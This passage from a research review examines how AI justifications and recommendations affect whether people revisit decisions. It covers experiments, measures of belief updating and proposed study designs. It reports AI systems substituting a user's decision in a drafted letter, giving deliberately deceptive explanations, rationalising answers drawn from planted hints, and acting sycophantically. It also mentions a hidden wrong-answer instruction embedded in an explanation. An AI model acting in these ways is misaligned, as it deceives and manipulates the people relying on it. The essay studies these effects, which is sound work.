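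Random assignment allows a rough estimate. Suppose that being asked had no effect on the people who declined. The difference between the whole permission group and the compliance group must then come from the 61% who listened:

(57.4 − 43.3) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 23 points

On that assumption, hearing the assistant's view explains most of the gap, and prior doubts explain very little. But with about 60 people in each group, the 14-point difference this calculation starts from could be due to chance. The question "Would you like to hear my view?" may also make people wonder what they have missed, even if they decline.

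### Changing a decision without an argument

Substitution led to the most reversals, although the assistant offered no argument. Forty-five of the 60 participants sent the suspension letter. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, while the other 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. Participants rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the one that complied.

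Yang asked for people's final decision only after they had dealt with the letter. Some of the 34 may have noticed the change and liked it, while others may have sent the letter without noticing and then adopted its position. The second possibility resembles the 2005 experiment in which people defended choosing a face they hadn't chosen.

Participants couldn't edit the letter but could ask for changes. The assistant corrected the letter if they pointed out that it should announce a full exit, but if they complained only about the wording, it tidied the letter and kept the substituted decision.

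The experiment doesn't show that any of these people decided badly, because the startup was fictional and suspending an investment until more funding arrives can be sensible. Yang excluded 125 people because of a problem on the recruitment platform, but including them barely changed how many people sent letters.

### Must a justification be true to persuade?

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested false justifications directly in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems* (2024). Their 1,192 participants judged whether statements such as news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes misclassified them on purpose. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong classification alone did. People who scored well on a test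 of reflective thinking were not reliably harder to mislead.

Participants found an explanation less credible when its reasons failed to support its conclusion. This fits the verification account of explanations, since readers can notice a gap in the logic from the text alone. A false claim is much harder to catch, because readers must already know it is false or look it up. Deceptive explanations may also have an advantage over honest ones because they can include whatever made-up facts would be most convincing.

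The participants received a verdict and often a justification, but no later evidence against the verdict, so we don't know whether a belief based on a false explanation is harder to correct than one based on a true one. It might be easier, because someone who discovers one invented fact could reasonably reject the rest.

A model can give reasons that don't reflect how it reached its answer even when it hasn't been instructed to deceive. In Afolabi and colleagues' test with planted hints, the model often took its verdict from the hint and fitted medical reasons to it. A physician reading those reasons would see an ordinary clinical argument.

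### Do models stick to their own losing investments?

Models might also defend their past decisions if they become attached to them, as people sometimes do in research on escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave language models a two-stage investment task. A model first chose where to invest, learned how the investment had performed, and then decided where to put more money. No human took part, and the model was given no earlier AI recommendation or justification.

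Models deciding alone showed very little escalation, but it was common in other set-ups. When several models discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one outranked another. When the scenario described heavy organisational and personal pressure to continue, models put an average of about 69% of the money into failing divisions.

A model doesn't seem to defend an earlier choice just because it made it, but the surrounding text can lead it to do so. Yang's results also suggest this, because the models wrote every message when there was no earlier conversation to contradict. A doctor who asks about a diagnosis in the same chat that produced it gives the model all of its earlier arguments to build on.

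### What a defence is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a defence should reassure anyone. Suppose an AI tool is right 75% of the time, so the odds that a given recommendation is right are 3:1. A physician objects, and the tool defends its answer. The physician should then update the odds like this:

new odds = 3 × (how often it defends right answers ÷ how often it defends wrong ones)

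If the tool defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a defence raises the odds that it is right from 3:1 to about 3.2:1, or from 75% to 76%. The physician learns almost nothing from the defence, however well written it is. If the tool defended 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, a defence would double the odds to 6:1, or 86%. A retreat by this second tool would be even more informative. It would withdraw 10% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, so a retreat would lower the probability that the original answer was right to about 35%.

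A sycophantic tool fails in the same way as a stubborn one, because its response to a challenge reveals little about whether its first answer was right. If 75% of its first answers are right, and it abandons 90% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones when challenged, then an abandoned answer still has a 74% chance of being right.

The percentages here are invented. Real ones can't be drawn from the consultants' study because the researchers used a case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, which provides little evidence about how it defends right answers. A developer could measure both rates by raising the same objections to a large set of answers, some right and some wrong. The rates would also depend on the objection, because a good tool should change its answer more often when given a contradictory biopsy than when asked "Are you sure?"

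The number of reasons in a defence is also a poor guide to whether the recommendation was right, because the tool can select them after the user objects. The credit models in Geng and colleagues' study used 24 inputs. If 30% of those inputs looked unfavourable even for a typical borrower who repays, the file would contain about seven facts against that borrower. A model asked to defend a refusal could list five of them whether or not the refusal was right. An officer who treated each one as new evidence would become more confident in the refusal with every reply.

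A defence can still be useful if it points to something the officer missed and can check. In the earlier example, late payments accounted for nine of the 16 points that the applicant's file added to the risk of default. If the officer says that those payments belong to somebody else and the AI replies by citing the applicant's credit grade, the grade may be relevant, but the original estimate already included it, and the nine points still have to be subtracted.

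## How can one tell that an explanation is keeping people from revisiting?

Researchers have to study people's behaviour to find out whether a tool's defences of its wrong answers stop anyone from reopening a decision. Knowing how often the tool defends those answers isn't enough. Most existing measures record how far people move towards an AI's advice when they first see it. Researchers can adapt these measures to describe how people respond to later evidence, but with each one they could mistake something else for an effect of the AI.

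### Switches and smaller changes

The simplest measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = people who change their answer ÷ people who had a reason to change it

The switch rate is the share of disagreements with an AI in which people adopt its answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the rate was 42.9% overall, 48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. A study of revisiting would instead measure how many people revisited their decision, out of everyone who received evidence against it.

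The measured rate of harmful switches depends on which cases are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study mentioned earlier, 28 experts each estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI, giving 560 AI-assisted estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 cases, an expert switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate, and in 29 cases a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a mistake. The study reports a harmful switch rate of 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 estimates. But a harmful switch is possible only when the expert starts out right and the AI estimate is wrong. If that was true of, say, 100 estimates, the rate among those cases would be 38%.

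A switch rate also ignores any change that stops short of a new decision. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore use two measures. A "belief switch" occurs when someone crosses from one side of 50% to the other. A "belief shift" is the number of points they move towards the AI's position:

belief shift = direction × (belief afterwards − belief before)

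The direction is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if the AI opposes it. The same formula works for any new evidence. If a physician is 80% sure of a diagnosis and drops to 60% after a test result that counts against it, she has shifted −1 × (60 − 80) = 20 points towards the test result, even though she hasn't switched diagnosis.

In one experiment, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI's message about each one, and judged it again. In 21.0% of cases they switched to the AI's side, and in another 9.0% they became less sure but stayed on their own side. Counting only switches would miss the second group, which made up three in ten of all movements towards an AI that disagreed. Very confident messages also shifted beliefs further than hesitant ones (13.2 points against 10.6), but did not significantly increase the number of switches.

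In one experiment, participants seemed to move away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases. Some had misread that position, and the figure fell to 12.2% when measured against what participants thought it was. A study of revisiting should likewise ask people what they think the new evidence means, because a physician who sticks with a decision may have misread a lab report rather than refused to reconsider. The experiment varied how much supporting detail the AI's messages gave, but it did not show participants later evidence that contradicted those messages.

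### Measuring the pull of a number

When people give numbers instead of choosing between two answers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI's figure of 20% and settles on 30% has a weight of (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40) = 0.5. The formula is unreliable when the AI's figure is close to the person's first estimate. If the AI's figure is 41% and the pathologist settles on 44%, the weight is 4, and if the AI's figure is 40%, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

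*Stuck on Suggestions* uses a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

size of move from first estimate ÷ (size of move from first estimate + remaining distance to advice)

The 44% now gives 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.57. But this version doesn't account for direction. If the AI's estimate is 20% and the pathologist moves from 40% to 35%, the score is 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.25. Moving away from the AI, from 40% to 50%, gives the same score, 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. The study's average of 0.51 comes from this version, so it includes some movement that had nothing to do with following the AI.

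The study's main test of anchoring is a mixed-effects regression, which uses all the estimates at once and allows for some experts tending to answer higher than others:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + expert's usual tendency

The 0.44 is the anchoring coefficient. For the pathologist who started at 40% and saw 20%, the two middle terms add up to about 31% (22 + 8.8). The coefficient was 0.41 when experts could take their time and 0.48 when they had a ten-second countdown. It was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

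These coefficients could be large even if the experts had ignored the AI, so a large coefficient doesn't show that the AI influenced them. The experts made their second estimates by looking at the same tissue again at least two weeks later. Suppose an image contains 20% tumour cells and an expert's first estimate was 40%. The second estimate would probably be lower with or without the AI, but if the AI's estimate was also 20%, the regression would count the drop as the AI's influence. If the experts and the AI were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, both coefficients would be somewhat below 0.5 even if no expert had looked at the AI's estimates.

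The same problem affects the comparisons. Hurried first estimates are less reliable, which would raise the AI's coefficient even if its influence stayed the same. Where the AI was closer to the truth, the experts' first estimates were by definition worse and had more room to improve when revisited.

The AI probably had some influence, since the experts' average error fell from about 14 points to 12. Measuring how much would have required a group that looked twice without the AI. The study also couldn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the AI always showed similar example images and marked the cells it had detected. No expert received later evidence against the AI's figure.

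A more useful fraction for measuring revisiting would divide how far people move by how far the new evidence should move them. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a contrary test result should have lowered a physician's belief from 0.80 to 0.33, a drop of 0.47. A physician who drops only to 0.60 has moved 0.20 ÷ 0.47, or 43% of the way.

### Moving too little or not at all

An average of this kind can result from different reactions. Suppose a test result should lower 100 physicians' confidence by 20 points, but the average drop is ten. Every physician may have dropped by ten points, which would mean they all underrated the test. Or 50 may have dropped by 20 while the other 50 didn't move, in which case those who didn't move may never have considered the test.

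A two-part model separates these possibilities by estimating whether a belief changes at all and, if it does, how far. *The Belief Update Gate* applies this idea to the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. After participants in that experiment learned whether an AI had answered correctly, their beliefs about it moved on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They looked like cautious learners because this average combined two kinds of reports. In 67.3% of the 7,200 reports, the stated belief didn't change at all, and in the rest it changed by nearly the required amount. In the reanalysis, the slope relating actual changes to the required ones was 0.494 overall and 0.949 among the reports that changed.

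Multiplying 0.949 by the 32.7% of reports that moved gives only 0.31. The overall slope is higher largely because people were more likely to move when the feedback differed more from their beliefs.

Much of the apparent caution therefore came from reports that didn't change. Selecting only the reports that changed makes people look more responsive, so those reports don't show that the people who moved were reasoning almost perfectly. For example, a participant who rounds to the nearest ten and whose confidence falls from 74% to 71%, 68% and then 64% would report 70%, 70%, 70% and 60%. The first two changes disappear, and the last looks more than twice as big as it was.

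Still, rounding probably doesn't explain all of the unchanged reports. Some participants never changed a report in 30 rounds, although their feedback had been about as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of each task, their estimates were an average of 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others, so being right from the start doesn't explain why they never changed them.

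The AI in this experiment gave no explanations, and the feedback was about the AI's accuracy rather than a decision the participant had made. But a justification could affect either part of the model, by making fewer people reconsider or by making those who do reconsider change their minds less.

### An ideal decision-maker with the same information

Researchers also need a standard for judging the decisions, because neither kind of movement is good or bad in itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. The ideal decision-maker also knows how reliable each answer is in cases like this one, and always picks the more reliable one.

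Suppose people alone are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 75%. Always following the AI would give the baseline score of 75%. The ideal decision-maker would score 90%, so working together could add up to 15 points. If people working with the AI score 80%, they gain 5 points, a third of the possible improvement.

The framework then asks why they fell short. It imagines an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as these people did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. Say this one scores 88%:

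reliance loss = (90 − 88) ÷ 15 = 13%

discrimination loss = (88 − 80) ÷ 15 = 53%

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In this invented example, discrimination loss is four times as large as reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve decisions because they encouraged overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more, and the explanations didn't noticeably reduce that loss. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the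 participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown that people and AI do better together.

The ideal is hard to estimate when every case is unique, because a computer given the outcomes can fit each one as if it had been predictable. The estimate is then too high, which makes people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

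In this framework, an explanation never changes what the ideal decision-maker does, because it is derived from the case and the AI's output, which the ideal decision-maker already understands completely. Real people don't have that complete understanding, so an explanation can teach them something. For example, a physician who learns that an AI relies on a patient's age also learns something about when it is likely to fail. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore distinguishes the most that an explanation could add to someone's decisions from the effect of showing it to them. Researchers use the ideal decision-maker only as a benchmark. As *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) points out, this doesn't require people to think like the ideal decision-maker.

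The experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed included no later evidence, but the same approach could score each failure to revise by how much accuracy it loses, whereas a revision rate counts all failures equally. A physician who keeps the first diagnosis after a contrary test loses 34 percentage points of accuracy if the test leaves that diagnosis with a probability of 0.33, but only four if it leaves it at 0.48.

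### What reading times can reveal

Reading times can help distinguish people who considered the evidence and kept their decision from people who never looked at the evidence. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyses 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw its main reasons as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

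When the AI agreed with participants, they took 54% as long over their final choice as when it disagreed. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% didn't comply. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so most of those who didn't comply probably saw no reason to read on. A few may have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong.

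If people read least when the AI agrees with them, then someone who makes the same error as the AI is the least likely to notice a flaw in its explanation. But a quick decision doesn't prove carelessness. Participants who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because easy cases took less time.

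Taking longer to decide doesn't prove good judgement either. Participants spent four times as long on their final choice with a text explanation as with none, partly because text takes longer to read. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text clearly affected their decisions, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

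The study estimated that text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, which it describes as making people 6.5 times as likely to switch. For someone with a 36% chance of switching, this would raise the chance to about 79%, which is only a little over twice as likely. The estimate is very imprecise and applies only to people with no AI experience.

The result most relevant to revisiting is that participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. They may have become attached to a choice they had worked on. They could also have had better reasons for it, but this is less likely because first choices were right between 63% and 67% of the time however long people took. These participants saw an AI's suggestion and often an explanation, but they received no new facts about the student afterwards.

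### A direct test

An experiment that tests whether a justification keeps people from revisiting a decision has to include the decision, the justification and contrary evidence, in that order. Physicians could read a case with an AI's recommendation and record their decision. Researchers would then randomly assign those who accepted the recommendation to read either a justification for it or a neutral summary of the same length, so that both groups spend time on the case and see the same facts. Finally, researchers would give a randomly chosen part of each group a test result that counts against the decision, and ask everyone to decide again.

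Researchers should randomise who sees the justification after people have made their first decision. As in the earlier example with two groups of 100 physicians, showing it sooner can change who accepts the recommendation. Comparing only those who accepted would then confuse the justification's effect on whether people accept with its effect on whether they later change their minds. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by selecting or adjusting for something the treatment could have changed. If every physician has already accepted the recommendation when they are randomised, the groups differ only by chance before they read anything.

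The experiment therefore tests a justification that arrives after the decision, like a chatbot's reply to a question. Many tools instead show their reasons with the recommendation. To test those, researchers would have to randomise who sees an explanation at the start and include everyone who saw the recommendation in the analysis.

The table shows invented results, as the share of physicians who change their decision.

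| | No new evidence | Contrary evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Justification | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

The column without new evidence is necessary because some people change their minds anyway, as many did in Yang's investment experiment even when the assistant complied. The effect of the justification on how people respond to evidence is therefore:

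(40 − 5) − (60 − 10) = −15 percentage points

With 100 physicians in each of the four cells, the standard error is the square root of the summed variances:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.079

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −30 points to just above zero, so 400 physicians wouldn't be enough to rule out chance. The experiment would need about 216 people in each cell, or 864 in total, to have an 80% probability of detecting an effect this large, compared with the 28 people in the pathology study.

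Researchers could ask each physician to judge several cases, but one physician's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between those answers were 0.1, ten cases judged by one physician would provide about as much information as five judged by different physicians, and the experiment would need roughly 165 physicians. Physicians might begin to expect bad news after every decision, so their first cases would be the most informative.

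### What the 15 points would mean

The size of the effect depends on how researchers express it. Contrary evidence multiplies the odds of revision by 13.5 without a justification (from 1:9 to 3:2) and by 12.7 with one (from 1:19 to 2:3). A researcher using logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, would therefore find that the evidence had almost the same effect in both groups.

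Both analyses are correct. The justification roughly halves the odds of revision whether or not new evidence arrives. We would expect this from double counting, where a justification makes people too sure before the test but they respond normally to its result. Still, out of every 100 physicians who see the contrary result, 20 more keep their decision than would without the justification, and the consequences for their patients are the same whether or not the physicians responded normally. Researchers should choose their measure before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

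Just before physicians get the test result, the experiment could ask how confident they are, which would help to detect double counting. But the question could change how they respond, as the theory by Eyster and colleagues predicts, and Blackwell and colleagues note that questions asked before an experimental treatment can influence what people do after it. The experiment could ask only a randomly chosen half of the physicians and check whether the other half revise their decisions more often.

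Making physicians click to open the test result would also help. Suppose 75% open it without a justification and 50% with one, and in both groups 80% of those who open it change their decision. These rates give the 60% and 40% in the table, and the justification seems to work entirely by discouraging people from looking. However, those who open the result despite reading a justification may have been the most doubtful to begin with. Comparing only those who opened it repeats the mistake that Montgomery and colleagues describe, so the main analysis should still count everyone.

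### Telling stubbornness from judgement

A lower revision rate isn't always bad. If a justification reminds physicians of sound reasons for a diagnosis, it might keep them from abandoning it because of a weak or irrelevant result. The experiment should therefore give some physicians misleading evidence that appears to count against the diagnosis but shouldn't change it, such as an alarming blood test result from a sample the lab has marked as damaged.

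Physicians must be able to see that this evidence is weak. If a result is wrong but looks sound, a good physician should change the decision, and anyone who kept it would be right only by luck.

The table shows two possible outcomes, again with invented numbers.

| | Revise after strong evidence | Revise after misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No justification | 60% | 30% |
| Justification causes stubbornness | 40% | 10% |
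| Justification improves judgement | 55% | 10% |

In the middle row, the justification lowers both rates by 20 points, so physicians resist good evidence as much as bad. In the bottom row, it prevents many unnecessary changes and few necessary ones. An experiment without misleading evidence would show fewer revisions in both cases, and researchers might conclude that a useful explanation was harmful.

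Telling these two outcomes apart takes more people. Researchers would need about 275 in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between the two drops in the bottom row. They would also need to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If abandoning a correct diagnosis is dangerous and keeping a wrong one for another day is not, the explanation could be worth providing even with the results in the middle row.

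### Looking for the effect in real records

Hospitals and banks already have records of many decisions that people made with AI tools, and an audit of these could show what happens outside an experiment. Auditors would need the time of each recommendation, decision, later result and change of decision. They would also need to know which explanation the tool displayed, whether anyone opened it, and when the person responsible saw the new result. The last of these matters because a physician who kept a treatment unchanged on Tuesday did not ignore a scan report that arrived on Thursday. To judge which changes were improvements, auditors would need the eventual outcome, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a default.

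Even complete records could be misleading, because later evidence often exists only if somebody looked for it. Suppose 100 patients have a wrong diagnosis that another test would contradict. Without explanations, physicians doubt 30 of the diagnoses enough to order the test, and they change 27. With explanations, they order only 20 tests and change 18 diagnoses. Physicians revise 90% of the contradicted diagnoses in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at those would conclude that explanations did no harm, even though they left nine more patients with the wrong diagnosis. Banks face a more extreme version of this problem when they refuse loans, because they can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid them.

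Timing can also mislead an auditor, because the longer a decision stands, the more time a physician has to open its explanation. If a physician opens an explanation on day 20, the original decision has usually lasted at least 20 days. An auditor who compared decisions with and without views would therefore find that the viewed ones lasted longer, even if the explanations had no effect. To reduce this problem, the auditor could classify each decision by whether the physician opened the explanation on the first day, and count only changes after that day. This wouldn't remove the differences between physicians who open explanations and those who don't, or between easy and hard cases.

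To deal with those differences, a hospital would have to randomise which patients' cases include explanations, and compare everyone in the two groups. This would work best for a treatment with a routine scan at a fixed time, such as the two-month scan in the lung-cancer example, because patients get the scan whether or not their physician has doubts. If physicians revised 60% of decisions after a contrary scan without explanations and 40% with them, the hospital would need about 95 such scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one treatment decision in 20 is followed by a contrary scan, that would require records of about 3,800 decisions across both groups.

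## Which changes to a tool make people look again?

Simpler experiments than the one just proposed have tested several ways of getting people to question an AI's recommendation. Some participants decided alone first, some had more time, and others saw evidence both for and against the recommendation. None of them later learned new facts about a case they had already decided. The results therefore show how each design affects people's first response to a recommendation, but they are only weak evidence of whether it would help when someone later learns of a test result or a missed payment.

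### Deciding before seeing the AI

People who answer before seeing the AI's output can't anchor their initial answer on it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output straight away. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and gave no explanation.

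The flags clearly influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported 20% of the findings with an AI confidence score of 55–59%, and 48% of those with a score of 60–65%. Among radiologists who decided before seeing the flags, the figures were 25% and 40%.

Deciding first seems to have made people slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. On the findings where radiologists are most likely to agree about the correct answer, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

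The first judgement may then have become an anchor itself. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that the AI contradicted, although the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures. Both groups ended up with the same X-rays and the same AI output, so under Bayes' rule they should have given much the same answers. At least one group probably weighted some of the information wrongly, but the experiment can't show which group. Effort may explain some of the reluctance, since those who decided first often spent little time on the AI's output after finishing their own reading.

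The radiologists could also mark a finding for a colleague's second opinion, which is the closest this study comes to measuring revisiting. When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who saw the AI from the start wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who decided first. Some radiologists never asked for one, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that deciding first could make people less inclined to look again at a disagreement. Deciding first took no measurable extra time. Its main drawback was that the radiologists rated the AI useful for only 17% of images, instead of 36%.

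A recorded first judgement could still help whoever reviews the case later. If a physician and an AI reached the same diagnosis separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than if the physician had seen the AI's answer first, so a colleague weighing a contrary test result needs to know which happened. But recording a judgement also gives the physician a position to defend. Davies's experiments suggest that writing out the reasons would make that position harder to give up, so it may be safer to ask only for a diagnosis and a probability.

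### More time for each case

Anchoring may also happen because people stop adjusting too soon. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave laypeople more time to move away from an AI's answer. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions, in cases where participants knew enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions with ten seconds per case and 67% with 25, though the extra time could have added anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

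In the second experiment, with 479 people, some participants had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high". The table shows how often people were right.

| Group | All cases | AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
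| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time on doubtful cases barely helped by itself. People did better when they also saw the label, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone might have worked as well. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who had both the label and the extra time were still 18 points less accurate than people who had never seen its answer.

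These results are old and come from a task that took seconds, in which the AI gave no reasons for its predictions. A physician with ten more minutes could order another test or call a colleague, which is more useful than looking at the same screen for longer. But people often don't revisit a decision because nobody reopens the case, and extra time for the first decision doesn't change that.

### Evidence for and against every option

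A bigger change is for the tool to stop making recommendations. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that an explanation which only defends it does little to help them criticise it. He proposes that the person should choose which possibilities to consider, while the tool supplies evidence for and against each. He thinks this matches how experts work, because they quickly narrow a problem to a few likely options and then test them. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where someone has time to explore. He also builds on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of reasoning, in which the last step is to revise the conclusion when new evidence appears.

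Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure that comes directly from Bayes' rule:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the option is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Weights are logarithms, so they add where odds would multiply. In base 2, the recommendation's factor of four and the contrary test's factor of eight in the earlier example become weights of +2 and −3 for the first diagnosis. The total is −1, or odds of 1:2, as before. The format is promising for revisiting decisions because a later result adds just one more number to each option.

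In the experiment, 302 laypeople judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. By design, the model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence on all three price levels and no prediction.

| Shown | Matched the model when it was wrong | Differed from it when it was right |
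|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The second and third groups did about equally well in the first column, so hiding the prediction seems to account for most of the drop there. Showing evidence on every option undid much of the harm in the second column. People in the third group took no longer than the others, and their stated confidence was a slightly better guide to whether they were right.

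Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on all three prices prevented about 21 wrong answers per 100 model mistakes, but lost about seven right answers per 100 correct predictions. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, showing its prediction would produce more correct answers than showing the evidence, even if everyone who avoided a wrong price found the right one.

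The approach also failed when the evidence was misleading. For one house, every feature counted in favour of a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The evidence comes from the model that would otherwise have made the prediction, so it carries the same mistakes. Later information from another source might expose those mistakes, but participants didn't receive any.

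Offering more options isn't enough by itself to make people look again. In the trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, radiologists still followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices when it listed five diagnoses. The list was ranked and contained no evidence against the top diagnosis, so it worked much like a recommendation.

### Reasons against the recommendation

A tool could also keep its recommendation and add a reason to reject it. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, tested this with 31 undergraduates in a mock online shop. Each student saw recommended smartphones with one reason in favour, and picked a phone. The shop then added a reason against, usually an advantage of a competing phone, such as a longer-lasting battery. When the students chose again, 45% picked a different phone.

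Students received a recommendation and a justification, made a choice, and then saw something that counted against it, which is unusually close to the sequence that matters for revisiting. But every student saw the two versions in the same order, and no group chose twice without seeing a reason against their choice. Some people change their minds whenever they are asked again, as many participants in Yang's investment experiment did. There is also no right answer about which phone to buy, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

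Most students reported that seeing both sides increased their trust, and many said it made them more willing to follow the recommendation. One wrote that a system that mentions drawbacks seems fairer and could influence them more. This is a slight concern for developers, because a token drawback could make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

A reason against a recommendation would be most useful for getting people to revisit their decision if it named something that could still happen. A tool that recommends immunotherapy might add that tumor growth on two successive scans would count against continuing. This resembles setting minimum targets in advance, one of the remedies that worked in Simonson and Staw's escalation experiment. An oncologist who has read the condition beforehand may find it harder to explain away the second scan.

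### Showing what the AI adds

An explanation could prevent double counting by marking which parts of the AI's prediction go beyond what the person already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* reports a 2025 test of this design. Each of the 421 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions.

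The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI could use these facts, but participants couldn't interpret them. One group saw only the prediction, a second also saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. The researchers chose the highlights using estimates that other people had made without an AI.

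The AI's help reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with plain SHAP values and 6.0 with no explanation. The highlights were thus modestly better than no explanation, while plain SHAP values added nothing. With a second AI that used only the four facts participants could understand, help with the highlights reduced the error by 5.3 points, less than that AI's average of 6.0 across all three displays. Highlights may make the AI's help less useful when the AI has little to add.

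Highlighting what people tend to miss also requires a record of how they decide unaided, and a hospital stops producing one when every physician sees the AI's output first. Asking physicians for their own judgement before they see it would solve that problem. But the highlights show what people in general tend to miss, so they could mark a fact that a particular physician has already considered. These participants also revised their estimates towards an AI's prediction, whereas a physician with a contrary test result may need to move away from one.

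### Source material for checking

An AI can show people examples to compare with the case in front of them. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis, and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. A physician who sees no resemblance is meant to doubt the AI. The 69 participants each read 12 X-rays, three with these examples and the rest with a heat map, with only the AI's diagnosis, or with no help.

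| Shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and similar X-rays | 69% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

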